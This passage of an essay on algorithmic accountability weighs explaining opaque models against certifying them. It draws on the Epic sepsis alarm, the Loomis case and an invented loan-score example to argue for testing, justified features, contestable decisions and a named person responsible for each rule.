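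Explanations of the alarms might well have revealed none of this. Each alarm could have come with sensible reasons, such as a fever and a fast heartbeat, and a nurse would have had no cause to doubt them. The 44 patients the model missed would have had no alarm to explain, and finding them required comparing the model's output with what happened to all the patients.

The test did not show why the model performed so badly. The health news outlet STAT reported that one of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so some alarms would have added nothing to what they knew. Anyone who understood the problem could have spotted this in a readable list of inputs. STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was changing the model and advising hospitals to train it on their own data.

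A model can also pass validation and still be harmful if the test measures the wrong outcome. For example, the health score that predicted cost instead of need could have passed a test of how accurately it predicted cost.

### Certifying performance instead of explaining

Afroogh, Ghassemi and colleagues propose certifying opaque models instead of explaining them. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence in a system, from reliance, which means depending on it because its results have been consistent and open to checking. Reliance doesn't require anyone to understand the system. Scientific communities would agree on certification protocols, and experts would help different groups of users work with the systems. Researchers would still study the inner workings of models, but wouldn't claim that this explains anything about the outside world.

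The sepsis alarm is a good argument for such protocols, because hospitals could have required a certificate before switching it on. Afroogh and colleagues exclude inherently interpretable models from their criticism and accept that post-hoc methods are useful for debugging. A hospital could follow both their advice and Rudin's by certifying an inherently interpretable model.

The main difficulty is that a certificate describes a model's overall performance, while a complaint is about one decision. Suppose an accredited body has certified that a lender's model is right 90% of the time. An applicant who believes the refusal was a mistake may be among the other 10%, but the certificate can't help them find out, or show whether the refusal depended on a typing error or on something the lender had no right to consider. In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli connects explanation to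 the need to challenge a decision or judge whether it was justified, since people can do neither without knowing how it was reached.

The strength of this objection depends on whose interests the decision serves. A patient and a hospital both want the patient to recover, and a false sepsis alarm usually leads only to an extra examination, so the patient can reasonably accept whatever method works best on average. Loomis and the state of Wisconsin wanted different things, and good average accuracy would not have helped him if his own score was wrong. Some medical decisions also involve conflicting interests. A patient turned away from a programme with limited places has lost a place to another patient, and may fairly ask why.

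### What the refused applicant still needs

The applicant with the 18-month-old account can read the whole loan score but has no reason to accept the point for account age.

The lender should first show that the point for account age works. In an invented example, the lender earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $3,000 on each default, so it makes money only if fewer than 25% of borrowers default. Among past borrowers with a missed payment and low debt, 21% of those with older accounts defaulted, compared with 29% of those with younger ones. The point therefore separates a profitable group of borrowers from an unprofitable one. Yet 71 of every 100 people the lender refuses because of the point would have repaid. The applicant could not have learned either fact from the score.

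The lender also needs a reason for using this feature rather than another. It could argue that a new account provides less evidence of how someone handles debt. But the rule disadvantages young people and recent immigrants, so the lender should record which alternatives it tried and how well they worked. Perhaps a measure of how regularly someone pays rent would predict default equally well.

Even a well-tested rule with a good reason behind it can be wrong about one person. This applicant may have had an account for 12 years and moved it to a new bank 18 months ago. Only the applicant knows that, and it will make no difference unless the applicant can contest the decision. Running the score again would give the same 4, so the reviewer must be able to consider evidence from outside the database and approve the loan despite the score.

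Finally, someone has to be responsible for the rule itself. *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools* (Strandburg, 2019) argues that explanations also matter within an institution, between the people who set its goals, those who write the criteria and those who apply them. In Loomis's case, the company chose the weights but the judge passed the sentence, so nobody in the courtroom could defend the score. A lender can avoid this by making a named manager responsible for the score and sending that person the results of every review. If 30 out of 100 appeals about account age come from people who have merely changed banks, the manager should replace the feature with the number of years since the applicant first had an account anywhere.
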